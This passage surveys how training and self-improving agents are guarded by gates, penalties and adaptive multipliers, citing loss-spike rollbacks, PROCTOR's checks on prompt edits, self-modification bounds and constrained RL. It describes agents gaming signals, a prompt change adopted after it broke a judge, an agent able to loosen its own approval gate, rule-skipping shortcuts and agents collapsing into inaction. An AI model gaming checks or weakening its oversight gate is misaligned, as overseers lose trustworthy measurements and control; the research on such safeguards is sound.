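*K2-Horizon* reports that during one stage of training, its 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training loss did not spike, so a gate on the loss would not have reacted. Both scores recovered by the next evaluation, so the drops may have come from a temporary change in how the model wrote its answers rather than a loss of ability. A gate on the test scores would have rolled back a run that recovered without help.

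### Injected failures and natural ones

Or tested the controller on two small models. ResNet-18, a standard image network, was trained to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and a Transformer was trained to predict the next character of a synthetic text. Each run lasted 250 steps, and Or repeated the experiments with 20 random seeds. Starting at step 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. Runs with and without the controller started from the same parameters and used the same batches in the same order.

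Without the controller, the probe loss jumped and then recovered slowly, at a pace that varied widely between seeds. The controller lowered the peak, sped up recovery and reduced the differences between seeds. In the image network, the overall size of the parameters also returned to normal after the failure with the controller, but stayed high without it. Rollbacks were rare outside the ten-step window. A simpler rule that rolled back on jumps in the training loss reacted late and often raised false alarms. Because Or shows these results as curves and does not report ε or α, readers cannot work out how much drift the gate would have allowed.

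An injected failure starts at a known time, so it is a good way to test whether the controller reacts promptly and leaves normal training alone. It can't show how often real failures take this form, or how well the gate handles slow decline. It also doesn't show that a rollback is better than a remedy that uses less compute. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a size limit, would have undone most of the amplification before the gradient reached the optimiser, but Or does not compare clipping with rollback.

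The comparison may also overstate the controller's benefit because of AdamW's running estimate of gradient size. With AdamW's default settings and otherwise steady gradients, ten gradients amplified 300-fold inflate this estimate so much that steps at the end of the run would still be about 60 times smaller than normal. The uncontrolled run would therefore recover slowly, which is a good argument for restoring the optimiser state but also makes the baseline easy to beat.

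Natural failures can be harder to get past than the one in Or's test, where the amplification ends after ten steps whatever the controller does, so the controller only has to reject bad updates until then. In the 375-billion-parameter run of *K2-Horizon*, the training loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run resumed from a checkpoint (a saved copy) at step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at step 199,538 in five of the six attempts that got that far. Training passed this point only after a rollback to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, the run resumed more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 allowed training to continue.

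*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) cites earlier work in which replaying the same batches from different checkpoints did not reproduce the spikes. The batches alone therefore do not explain the spikes, and the cause was probably partly in the saved state, which had looked healthy when the system saved it. Or's controller keeps only the latest accepted state, so it could retry from such a state forever. A more robust design would keep several older snapshots and go further back after repeated rejections. The K2 Team has an engineer decide when to go further back. Its monitor does not limit repeated restarts, and repeated failures at one step are the engineer's signal to choose an earlier checkpoint.

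A gate can also be too sensitive. *K2-Horizon* describes a case in which the training loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. A gate that checked each step alone with an ε of 0.1 would have rejected this harmless update. The monitor avoids this by requiring ten high losses in a row. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar approach to the K2 Team's previous model, in which engineers left a narrow spike alone but a cluster of wide ones led to a rollback.

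### Overhead

If the controller measures the probe loss every q steps, Or gives the average extra computation as

overhead = (1/q) × (cost of one probe measurement) / (cost of one training step).

The probe needs only a forward pass, while a training step also includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much compute. A training step therefore takes about three times as much compute per example as the probe. With 16 probe examples and training batches of 128, as in Or's image experiment, the overhead is about (16/128) × (1/3), or 4%, if the controller measures every step. Measuring every tenth step reduces it to 0.4%.

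Measuring less often weakens the guarantee, because the bound then covers only the models that the controller measures. A rejection also has to undo up to q steps. The formula leaves out the work that rejections waste and the memory for the snapshot. With AdamW, a snapshot holds each parameter's value and two running statistics for it. The system in *K2-Horizon* instead saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps, which reduces the overhead of snapshots but makes rollbacks discard more work. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps for the 375-billion-parameter model and 22,124 for a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

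### Trust regions and limits on KL divergence

Acceptance tests are much older than these controllers. A trust-region method, whose basic form *Structural conditions on trust-region radius updates. Part I* (2026) sets out, builds a simple local approximation of the objective. It chooses the step that most improves this approximation within a certain radius and then calculates

ρ = actual decrease in the objective / predicted decrease.

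*An Additively Preconditioned Trust Region Strategy for Machine Learning* (2025) explains that ρ, the ratio of the actual to the predicted decrease in the objective, is near 1 when the prediction was accurate and negative when the step made the objective worse. The method accepts the step if ρ is at least a threshold η. Otherwise it rejects the step and shrinks the trust-region radius. If the predicted decrease is 0.10 and η is 0.1, an actual decrease of 0.09 gives a ρ of 0.9 and passes, while an increase of 0.02 gives a ρ of −0.2 and fails.

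With a positive η, every accepted step improves the objective, which prevents the slow drift that Or's tolerance allows. A rejection also shrinks the radius, which limits the size of the next proposed step, whereas Or's controller only lets the optimiser try again. The method gates on the same quantity that it optimises, which seems to go against the advice to keep the two separate. This does no harm if the objective is what the user actually wants and the method can measure it exactly, because M and H are then the same.

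Random batches of data remove that exactness. *Adaptive Stochastic Optimization* (2020) points out that the local approximation may then be wrong at any step size, so shrinking the radius may not help.

In reinforcement learning, a related gate limits how far a policy moves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then takes many gradient steps on it. As the policy changes, the old experience becomes less informative about it. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes an implementation that takes up to 80 steps per batch but stops once the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold, with a default target of 0.01.

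This gate stops further steps but does not undo the one that crossed the threshold. It also measures divergence only on a sample, and *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that a small divergence there does not by itself guarantee a small divergence over all the situations the policy may meet. Because the comparison restarts with each batch, the policy can drift far over many batches, as the probe loss can under Or's moving reference.

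Experiments with stopping on KL divergence gave mixed results. *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dossa, Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that both stopping and a stricter version that also rolls back the update made PPO less sensitive to the number of steps per batch. But *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) found that stopping slowed learning considerably and did not always improve the final result.

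The threshold also matters a great deal. In *Optimize Wider, Not Deeper* (2026), PPO scored 2,142 on a simulated four-legged walking task with a threshold of 0.02, and between 295 and 823 with the other three thresholds tested. Each figure is an average of only three runs, but the gap is far larger than the variation between runs.

### Gates around agents that edit themselves

Gates can also control changes to an agent's written instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes PROCTOR, a system that improves the prompts of agents that review contracts and code. One language model diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, grades the draft. None of them can apply a change. Only a separate coordinating agent can do that, and a change must pass three checks in order:

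1. Mechanical rules limit a change to one new example and two edited instructions in normal cases. They also reject text that tells the agent to read files or run commands, and any change that breaks the prompt's required output format.
2. The Teacher judges whether the change is general, concise and workable.
3. The coordinator applies the change and runs the tests again. If the pass rate falls, it undoes the change.

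The Teacher cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. Wahi adopted this order after an early prototype replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's answers became unreadable, and the software silently gave every item a 3 out of 5. These default scores happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ones, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the ruined prompt.

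Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The Teacher had approved six of these, but they lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that a judge's approval of a text does not predict how well the text will work. The checks were sometimes wrong too, as two of the rejections enforced a stricter limit on examples than the one in the drafting model's instructions.

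Wahi also tried to improve the judge itself. In six rounds, the judge rated the quality of 54 code repositories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores. The exact percentages that Wahi reports correspond to these counts:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
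| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscription leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that it helped to make the judge give its reasons first, and that rewriting the guidance achieved nothing. The evidence is thin, because the last round had only three more matches than the first, each round ran once, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54 repositories. The six approved changes that failed are stronger evidence for putting mechanical checks above the judge.

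Mechanical checks catch only what their designers thought to list. In PROCTOR's two contract suites, a language model decides whether each answer passes, so the final check can compare pass rates exactly and still be affected by that model's scoring errors.

Noise is also a problem for any gate that keeps whatever scores better. In *PACE* (2026), agents proposed changes to their own prompts, and a simple rule accepted each change that raised a noisy test score. On two question sets, the rule accepted 12 to 16 changes per run, of which 67% to 93% were not real improvements. The agents ended no better than they started. A gate that kept testing until the evidence was strong accepted almost none. *SAGE* (2026) adds that an average score can rise while the agent loses the ability to solve particular items, and proposes comparing the old and new versions item by item.

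A gate that has a 5% chance of accepting each worthless change will accept about five out of 100. *SGM* (2025) instead divides one error budget among all the decisions in a run, which keeps the chance of any false acceptance below a chosen limit. This guarantee requires each test to remain valid given everything that happened earlier in the run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines similar tests for agents that may learn to exploit the error the tests still allow, and states that the combination has no proof of safety.

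### A gate with a bound on true error

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove a stronger result than Or's because their bound covers true error, which is a predictor's average error over the whole distribution from which its data come. The signal is the predictor's error on a separate validation sample. Their rule has two gates. A modification must reduce validation error by at least 2u + g, where u is the largest likely gap between measured and true error and g is a chosen margin. It must also keep the learner within a family of predictors of limited capacity, which the designers fix before they see the validation data.

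With high probability, the measured error of every predictor in the family is within u of its true error. For an accepted change, it follows that

new true error ≤ new measured error + u ≤ old measured error − u − g ≤ old true error − g.

Every accepted change therefore reduces true error by at least g, which rules out slow drift and limits how many changes the gate can accept. If the error starts at 30%, the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, and g is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

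The capacity limit is essential. Wang and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. They prove that a self-modifying learner remains guaranteed to learn from a finite sample, whatever the data distribution, only if the set of all predictors it could reach has a bounded VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move between all such families can reach every possible predictor and will eventually find one that fits the validation sample by luck.

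This protection makes the gate very strict. Ignoring constants, u is about √(K/n) for a family of VC dimension K and a validation sample of n examples. If K is 1,000 and n is 100,000, u is 0.1, and the gate rejects any change that improves the measured error by less than 20 percentage points. Large neural networks have far higher capacity, so the rule would block almost every change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often do much better than worst-case bounds predict, and they offer no experiments. They also assume in their proof that the data distribution never changes.

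The guarantee also requires that the agent cannot weaken the gate. An agent that can edit its own approval rule may gain from loosening it, and a second gate to protect the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only edits that provably preserve the capacity limit. PROCTOR takes the simpler precaution of giving no write access to the models that propose and grade changes.

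## Fixed penalties and adaptive multipliers

A gate can reject a bad update, but it does not help the learner propose a better one. A penalty does, because it adds the monitored signal M, or its shortfall, to the training objective. But M then no longer meets Or's externality condition.

The form of the penalty determines where the pressure on M stops. Suppose a learner can reach any M from 0 upwards, its task score is J = 1 − M², and the threshold τ is 0.5. The best acceptable choice is M = 0.5, which gives J = 0.75. Three penalties with a constant weight λ lead the learner to these values of M:

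| Objective | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J + λM | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| J − λ·max(0, τ − M) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| J − λ·max(0, τ − M)² | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The linear term gives the right answer only when its weight is exactly 1. The shortfall penalty gives the right answer for any weight of 1 or more, because it stops rewarding increases in M once M reaches τ. Squaring the shortfall makes the objective smoother, but the penalty's gradient then shrinks toward zero as M approaches τ, so the learner always stops slightly short of τ.

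### When a fixed weight matches a constraint

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should stop using fixed linear terms for non-negotiable requirements. They exempt penalties applied only to the violation, which they consider a sound way to solve constrained problems. Like most of this literature, they work with losses, minimising f subject to g ≤ ε. Here f is −J, g is −M and ε is −τ.

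A linear term works when f and g are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). The solution of the constrained problem then normally has a weight λ* at which the two gradients cancel, so that ∇f + λ*∇g = 0. This means the weighted sum f + λ*g is flat at the solution, and a convex function has its minimum wherever it is flat. The right fixed weight therefore leads to the same solution as the constraint. In the example above, λ* is 1, which is also the amount by which J worsens for one more point of M. But nobody knows λ* before solving the problem.

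Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so there may be no right penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues show this with a problem in one variable: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. Cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, arcsin ε. If ε is 0.5, x is π/6, or about 0.52, and cos x is about 0.87.

A fixed weight c turns the problem into minimising cos x + c·sin x. The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − c·sin x, which is negative, so the curve is an arch and its lowest point must be at one end. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. There are three cases:

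- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the constraint fails.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0. The constraint holds with room to spare, but cos x is at its worst value, 1.
- If c is exactly 1, both ends are equally good.

No weight makes arcsin ε the minimum of the weighted sum. The gradients cancel there when the weight is λ* = ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.58 for ε = 0.5, but the point is a maximum. Run B in the table of three runs is a discrete example of the same problem, since the constraint selected it but no weighted sum could.

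A shortfall penalty solves the cosine problem with a fixed weight. The sum cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) falls to 0.87 at x = π/6. Beyond that point it is an arch again and ends at 0.5c, so π/6 is the overall minimum for any c above 1.73. Gradient descent can still miss this minimum. With c = 2, a run that starts above x = 1.11 moves to π/2 instead. But since a fixed weight can give the right minimum here, the linear term had no suitable weight because it was linear, not because the weight was fixed.

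### The cost of finding a weight

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it can take many runs, because the weight sets the exchange rate between J and M rather than the level M reaches. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that weights have no straightforward relation to the resulting levels, and that tuning them can be as hard as solving the learning problem.

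Ramirez and colleagues measured this cost on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had to switch off about half its connections, and the penalty was a weight times its density, the share of connections still active. The experiment replicates one from *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022). They started with one weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tried the midpoint on a logarithmic scale:

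| Run | Weight | Density reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The search took seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of 50%, which is good evidence of how much computation tuning takes. Ramirez and colleagues add that overshooting, as in run 2, hurts performance. Their own figures do not show that a badly tuned weight does so, because training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs.

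### Letting the weight adapt

A multiplier replaces the search over weights with a rule that adjusts λ during a single run. The rule comes from the Lagrangian,

L(x, λ) = f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent chooses λ for each x to make L as large as possible. If x violates the constraint, L grows without limit as λ grows. If x meets it, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to f(x). Minimising this worst case over x is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

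A controller could set λ to the opponent's best choice at every step, but λ would then switch between extremes. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if λ has an upper limit, the best choice jumps from zero to that limit as soon as the learner crosses the threshold. The usual method instead moves λ a small step of size η in the direction that increases L. The slope of L with respect to λ is g − ε, which equals τ − M, so the update is

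λ ← max(0, λ + η(τ − M)).

The learner then takes an ordinary training step on J + λM with the new λ. Setting η to zero makes λ a fixed weight. The same update can keep policy entropy above a minimum or a reward model's score within a limit.

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simple classifier. The data were 400 points in a plane, half in each of two classes, and the average predicted probability of class 0 had to be at least 70%. An unconstrained classifier gives about 50% and labels almost every point correctly, so meeting the requirement means getting some points wrong. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as the multiplier's step size η. Six of the 20 show the pattern:

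| Value | Fixed weight: probability | Fixed weight: accuracy | Step size: probability | Step size: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 49.98% | 99.75% | 69.96% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.89% | 50.25% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 50.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |

None of the 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 step sizes for the multiplier λ did. The five smallest step sizes failed because λ grew too slowly over the 10,000 training steps. The closest fixed weight overshot the target by five percentage points and gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the multiplier.

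Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 may well find a fixed weight that works. The obvious candidate is 1.83, the value at which λ settled in nearly all the successful runs. The test therefore doesn't rule out fixed weights, but it shows that only a narrow range of them works, while the adaptive method works with a wide range of step sizes. For a controller that must work without supervision, that difference matters more than whether a suitable fixed weight exists.

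The multiplier also adds little to the running time. In the reported timings, it lengthened the classification run by 5.2% and a sparsity run by 1.6%, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Seven sparsity runs with fixed weights, at 8.17 minutes each, would take 57 minutes. A multiplier that keeps growing is often a sign that the learner cannot meet the constraint at all.

### Why multipliers overshoot

If λ starts at zero and is never clipped there, it equals η times the sum of all past shortfalls. Engineers call this integral control because the correction depends on the accumulated error rather than the current one. Suppose η is 0.1 and M stays 5 points below τ for ten steps. λ rises to 5 and is still 5 when M reaches τ. It falls only while M is above τ, so M overshoots. By the time λ has fallen far enough, M may already be dropping back below τ.

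Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, measured how overshooting a constraint affects accuracy. They trained an image classifier in which each constrained layer could keep at most 30% of its connections. With the plain multiplier update, the layers ended between 5.2 and 27.8 percentage points below the limit, so the network lost connections it was allowed to keep, and test accuracy was 84.1%. With a damped update, they ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and accuracy was 86.2%.

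*Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* introduced a simpler remedy, which resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. In the same test, it reached 85.3% accuracy, with layers up to 1.2 points over the limit. Sohrabi and colleagues object that a noisy reading can trigger the reset by mistake. If the constraint is binding, the reset also discards a weight that the learner still needs.

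The cosine problem is harder for a multiplier, because the solution is at the top of an arch. Near it, gradient steps move x away from the solution, and λ reacts only after the error has accumulated. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, a small deviation u from arcsin ε follows the equation of a spring:

u″ + A·u′ + α(1 − ε²)·u = 0, where A = −1/√(1 − ε²).

Here α measures how fast λ moves compared with x, and A acts as friction. Positive friction makes oscillations die out, but in this problem A is negative (−1.15 for ε = 0.5), so deviations grow. Ramirez and colleagues report that plain updates never converge on this problem, and that x either keeps oscillating around the solution or stops at one end of the range, depending on ε.

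### Damping with a proportional term

A proportional–integral (PI) controller adds a term for the current shortfall:

λ = max(0, κ·(current shortfall) + η·(sum of all shortfalls so far)).

The new term makes λ respond to the direction in which M is moving. Suppose η is 0.1, κ is 1 and the shortfall shrinks from 5 to 4. The plain update raises λ by 0.4. The PI update changes it by 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so λ starts to fall before M reaches τ. If the shortfall grows from 5 to 6, the plain update adds 0.6 and the PI update adds 1.6. Momentum speeds up ordinary training, but Sohrabi and colleagues show that applying it to a multiplier has the opposite effect to the new term, increasing λ more strongly when the shortfall is shrinking than when it is growing.

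In the cosine problem, the proportional term changes the friction from A to A + κ(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.5 this is −1.15 + 0.75κ, which is positive once κ exceeds 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues used κ = 12, and the method found arcsin ε for every ε they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. The required κ rises steeply with ε, to 4.6 at ε = 0.8 and 12.1 at ε = 0.9, where κ = 12 would be slightly too small.

The example also shows that κ is hard to choose, because the required value depends on the solution, which is unknown in advance. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that the method converges to any well-behaved local solution from nearby if κ is large enough for that solution and the step sizes are small enough. But a very large κ makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that progress is much slower in some directions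 than in others.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien's main result links PI control to the shortfall penalty. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a squared penalty to the multiplier term, so the effective weight is max(0, λ + κ(τ − M)). This weight reaches zero once M is λ/κ above τ, even if λ has not yet fallen. They prove that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian produce identical model parameters at every step if the constraint is an equality and the starting values match. For inequalities such as M ≥ τ, the paths differ but the two methods settle at the same solutions.

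This equivalence requires an update of λ after every gradient step, so it does not hold for controllers that read M less often. If a controller changes λ only every thousand steps, the linear term in the learner's objective stays fixed between changes. In the cosine problem, the learner would move to one end of the range before each correction. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in such cases, because it keeps the squared penalty in the learner's objective, where it acts at every step.

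Noise limits how much damping a controller can apply. In a test on fairness between groups, Sohrabi and colleagues found that the proportional term amplified noise in the measured constraint and made λ unstable. Feeding the term a moving average of the measurements solved the problem, and training accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 89% for the plain update. The largest violation still ended at about 1.7% with both methods.

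### Constrained reinforcement learning and PID control

PI control of multipliers comes from work on safe reinforcement learning, where the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a cost. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. The agent aims to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost at or below a limit d. The monitored signal M is then the negative of the cost, and τ is −d.

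Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed that the cost and λ rose and fell a quarter of a cycle apart, as they do under a badly tuned integral controller. They added a proportional term and a derivative term. The derivative term raises λ whenever the cost is increasing, even if it is still below the limit. They also divided the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large λ would not cause very large parameter changes.

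They tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals while avoiding hazards. The plain multiplier caused oscillation or slow overshoot in most tasks. A larger integral gain removed the oscillations but reduced the reward, because λ then swung between extremes and the agent often could not learn the task. The proportional term damped the cost and kept rewards high over a wide range of integral gains. The derivative term prevented overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit, which gives a supervising system more time to react.

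The gains depend on the reward's units. If all rewards are ten times larger, λ and every gain must be too. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning then changed little when they multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.1 to 10.

Later tests found PID control less robust. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied the derivative gain on a task in which a simulated car pushes an object. The violation rate was 51% with a gain of 1 and 99.8% with a gain of 0.001. On a second task, it was at least 99.8% with all three gains tested. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several constraints at once, only a narrow range of gains kept the costs steadily near their limits. Because both papers propose rival methods, PID control may not have been tuned well in these tests, but a controller that has to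 run unattended would face the same tuning problem.

Yu and colleagues replace the gains with a formula that gives λ as a smooth function of recent costs. The formula can raise λ before the average cost reaches the limit, because it gives extra weight to the costs of high-reward attempts. On HASARD, a set of first-person visual tasks, the method earned more than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within budget. It still needs some tuning, because the formula gives the exact constrained optimum only if one of its parameters matches the optimal multiplier, which is unknown, just as it is for a fixed weight.

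### When only the average meets the constraint

A reinforcement learning policy can mix actions at random, which the cosine problem does not allow. If a learner could spend half its time at x = 0 and half at x = π/2, its average sin x and average cos x would both be 0.5. That average cos x is better than 0.87, the best value at any single permitted x. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that, with the right weights, the best value of the Lagrangian in reinforcement learning equals the best reward that the constraints allow. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the two values differ, at 0.50 for the Lagrangian and 0.87 under the constraint.

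Even so, the right weights may not lead to the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. When it is at the base, it must go to one of the regions, and when it is in a region, it can stay there or return to the base. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

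In the weighted version, the agent earns 1 per step at the base and λ₁ or λ₂ per step in the two regions. No choice of weights makes the policy that the designers want earn more than every other policy. If either weight is above 1, the agent does best to stay forever in the region with the larger weight. If both are below 1, it moves between the base and a region, and spends at least half its time at the base. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

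Multiplier updates handle this by raising the weight of a neglected region until the agent goes there, then lowering it while the other region's weight rises, so the agent alternates between the two. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour over time meets the constraints and comes close to the best possible reward. But the policy at any one moment may ignore a region completely.

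A controller that stops such a run and saves the latest model may therefore keep one that fails the constraint, even if the run met it on average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by giving the policy λ as an input and continuing to update λ after training. A simpler precaution is to test the saved model with a gate, because multipliers make the learner more likely to pass but don't check the saved model itself.

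### When a penalty suits a signal better

Ramirez and colleagues list several objections to their own position. Fixed weights work with existing training software and need no extra machinery. Moderate tuning is often good enough. Constrained training can be unstable, and the damping that stabilises it adds more settings. A constraint that holds on the training data may also fail on new data. They reply that penalised training has the same problem with new data and only shifts the difficulty to choosing the weight. They add that a stated threshold makes it harder to weaken a requirement without anyone noticing, since lowering a weight can look like routine tuning.

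They more fully accept the objection that a penalty may be the better choice for a preference, or for a proxy with no clear threshold, because a constraint then draws a sharper line than the problem justifies. Many health signals are proxies of this kind. A model that exceeds a memory limit will not run, but nothing comparable happens at any particular value of policy entropy or probe loss, so where to set a threshold on them is a matter of the designer's judgement.

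Flaws in the signal complicate the choice further. In the first example of this section, J was 1 − M² and a weight of 1 gave the same result as the constraint M ≥ 0.5. Suppose the learner now finds a way to raise the reading without improving health, so that M = H + G, where G is the false part. Raising the reading this way is cheaper: J = 1 − H² − G²/4. The two rules now give very different results:

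| Rule | True health H | False part G | Reading M | Task score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule, before the flaw | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Constraint M ≥ 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The constraint limits the false part of the reading and protects the task score, as the common advice predicts. But it also lets the false part replace real health, which falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while the reading stays at the threshold. Under the fixed weight, real health is unchanged because real improvements still receive their full reward. The false part is also easier to notice under the fixed weight, since a reading of 2.5 would surprise an engineer who expected 0.5.

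The result depends on the assumption that G does not harm health. If gaming the signal also damaged the model, the fixed weight could easily be worse in both respects.

### Penalties on actions that a program can check

A penalty is safer if the signal is unlikely to give false readings. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) penalises individual actions that a simple program can recognise as bad, such as deleting files with a destructive command or acting before a required check. The motivating example is an agent that makes phone calls for a customer. Rewarding only the outcome does not discourage the agent from calling outside business hours or skipping an authentication step, and such shortcuts may raise its success rate.

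The method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a second reward for the steps taken to reach it. A rule engine examines each action and the state before it, subtracts a fixed amount for a violation, and adds a credit when the agent does what a rule requires. Training scales the two rewards separately so that neither dominates. If M is the negative of the number of violations, it is at most zero. A linear penalty on violations is therefore also a shortfall penalty with τ = 0, since an agent with no violations cannot reduce the penalty any further.

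A multiplier would work badly with this threshold of τ = 0. M can never exceed τ, so λ could rise after each violation but never fall. A designer who wanted λ to adapt would have to allow a small rate of violations. Li and Shi instead use a constant penalty and phase it out once the agent complies.

The path reward also helps when the outcome reward provides no training signal. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and the training method bases its update on how each attempt's reward compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the outcome rewards are all equal and produce no update. Suppose four failed attempts contain 0, 1, 3 and 0 violations, with a penalty of 1 per violation. The average path reward is −1, so training favours the two attempts without violations and discourages the one with three.

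Li and Shi tested the penalty on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks with real shell commands. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters five times with each method:

| Average per episode | Outcome and penalty | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Productive actions | about 13 | about 4 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and productive actions rose, so the agent had not simply stopped working. The difference in success is well within the variation between runs. However, both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so the test cannot show whether the penalty would hinder a capable agent, a limit Li and Shi acknowledge. On simpler administration and customer-service tasks, their full method combined high success with almost no violations.

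### Collapse into inaction

The penalty does not distinguish between an agent that avoids violations by working carefully and one that avoids them by doing nothing. Suppose success adds 1 to the reward and each violation subtracts w. On TerminalBench, the outcome-only agent succeeds in 12% of attempts and averages 3.71 violations per attempt, so its average reward is 0.12 − 3.71w. Doing nothing gives a reward of 0, which is higher whenever w is above about 0.03. Careful work would give a higher reward still, but the agent has to discover it first, and doing less is easier to learn.

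Li and Shi found this collapse when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems from miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics problems. A proof checker tested each step, and the penalty applied to steps that caused an error. With the penalty as the only signal, success fell to almost zero in all three runs, because a model can avoid errors by attempting no steps. With a credit added to the penalty, success still collapsed in two of the three runs but reached 100% in the third. The model kept working in every run with three other signals, none of which included a penalty. The exact figures mean little with so few runs, and Li and Shi rely only on the pattern of which signals avoided collapse.

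Training on the penalty alone amounts to maximising M, and it fails in the same way as the learning-rate controller that freezes its model to keep the loss stable.

Li and Shi draw four design rules from their experiments:

1. Penalise specific bad actions that a program can verify, and never a lack of progress. If unproductive steps carry a penalty, taking no steps avoids it.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
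3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid.
4. Make sure that the agent can find the compliant action early in training, and that the check is hard to game. Li and Shi add a few scripted demonstrations, because an agent cannot earn credit for something it never tries.

The outcome reward does not always prevent the collapse. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, Li and Shi applied general rules, such as confirming before making a change. The agent soon stopped making the risky changes, although many customers needed them. Rules taken from the airline's policy avoided this, but agents trained with them did no better on average than agents trained on the outcome alone. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and no simple rule could check that.

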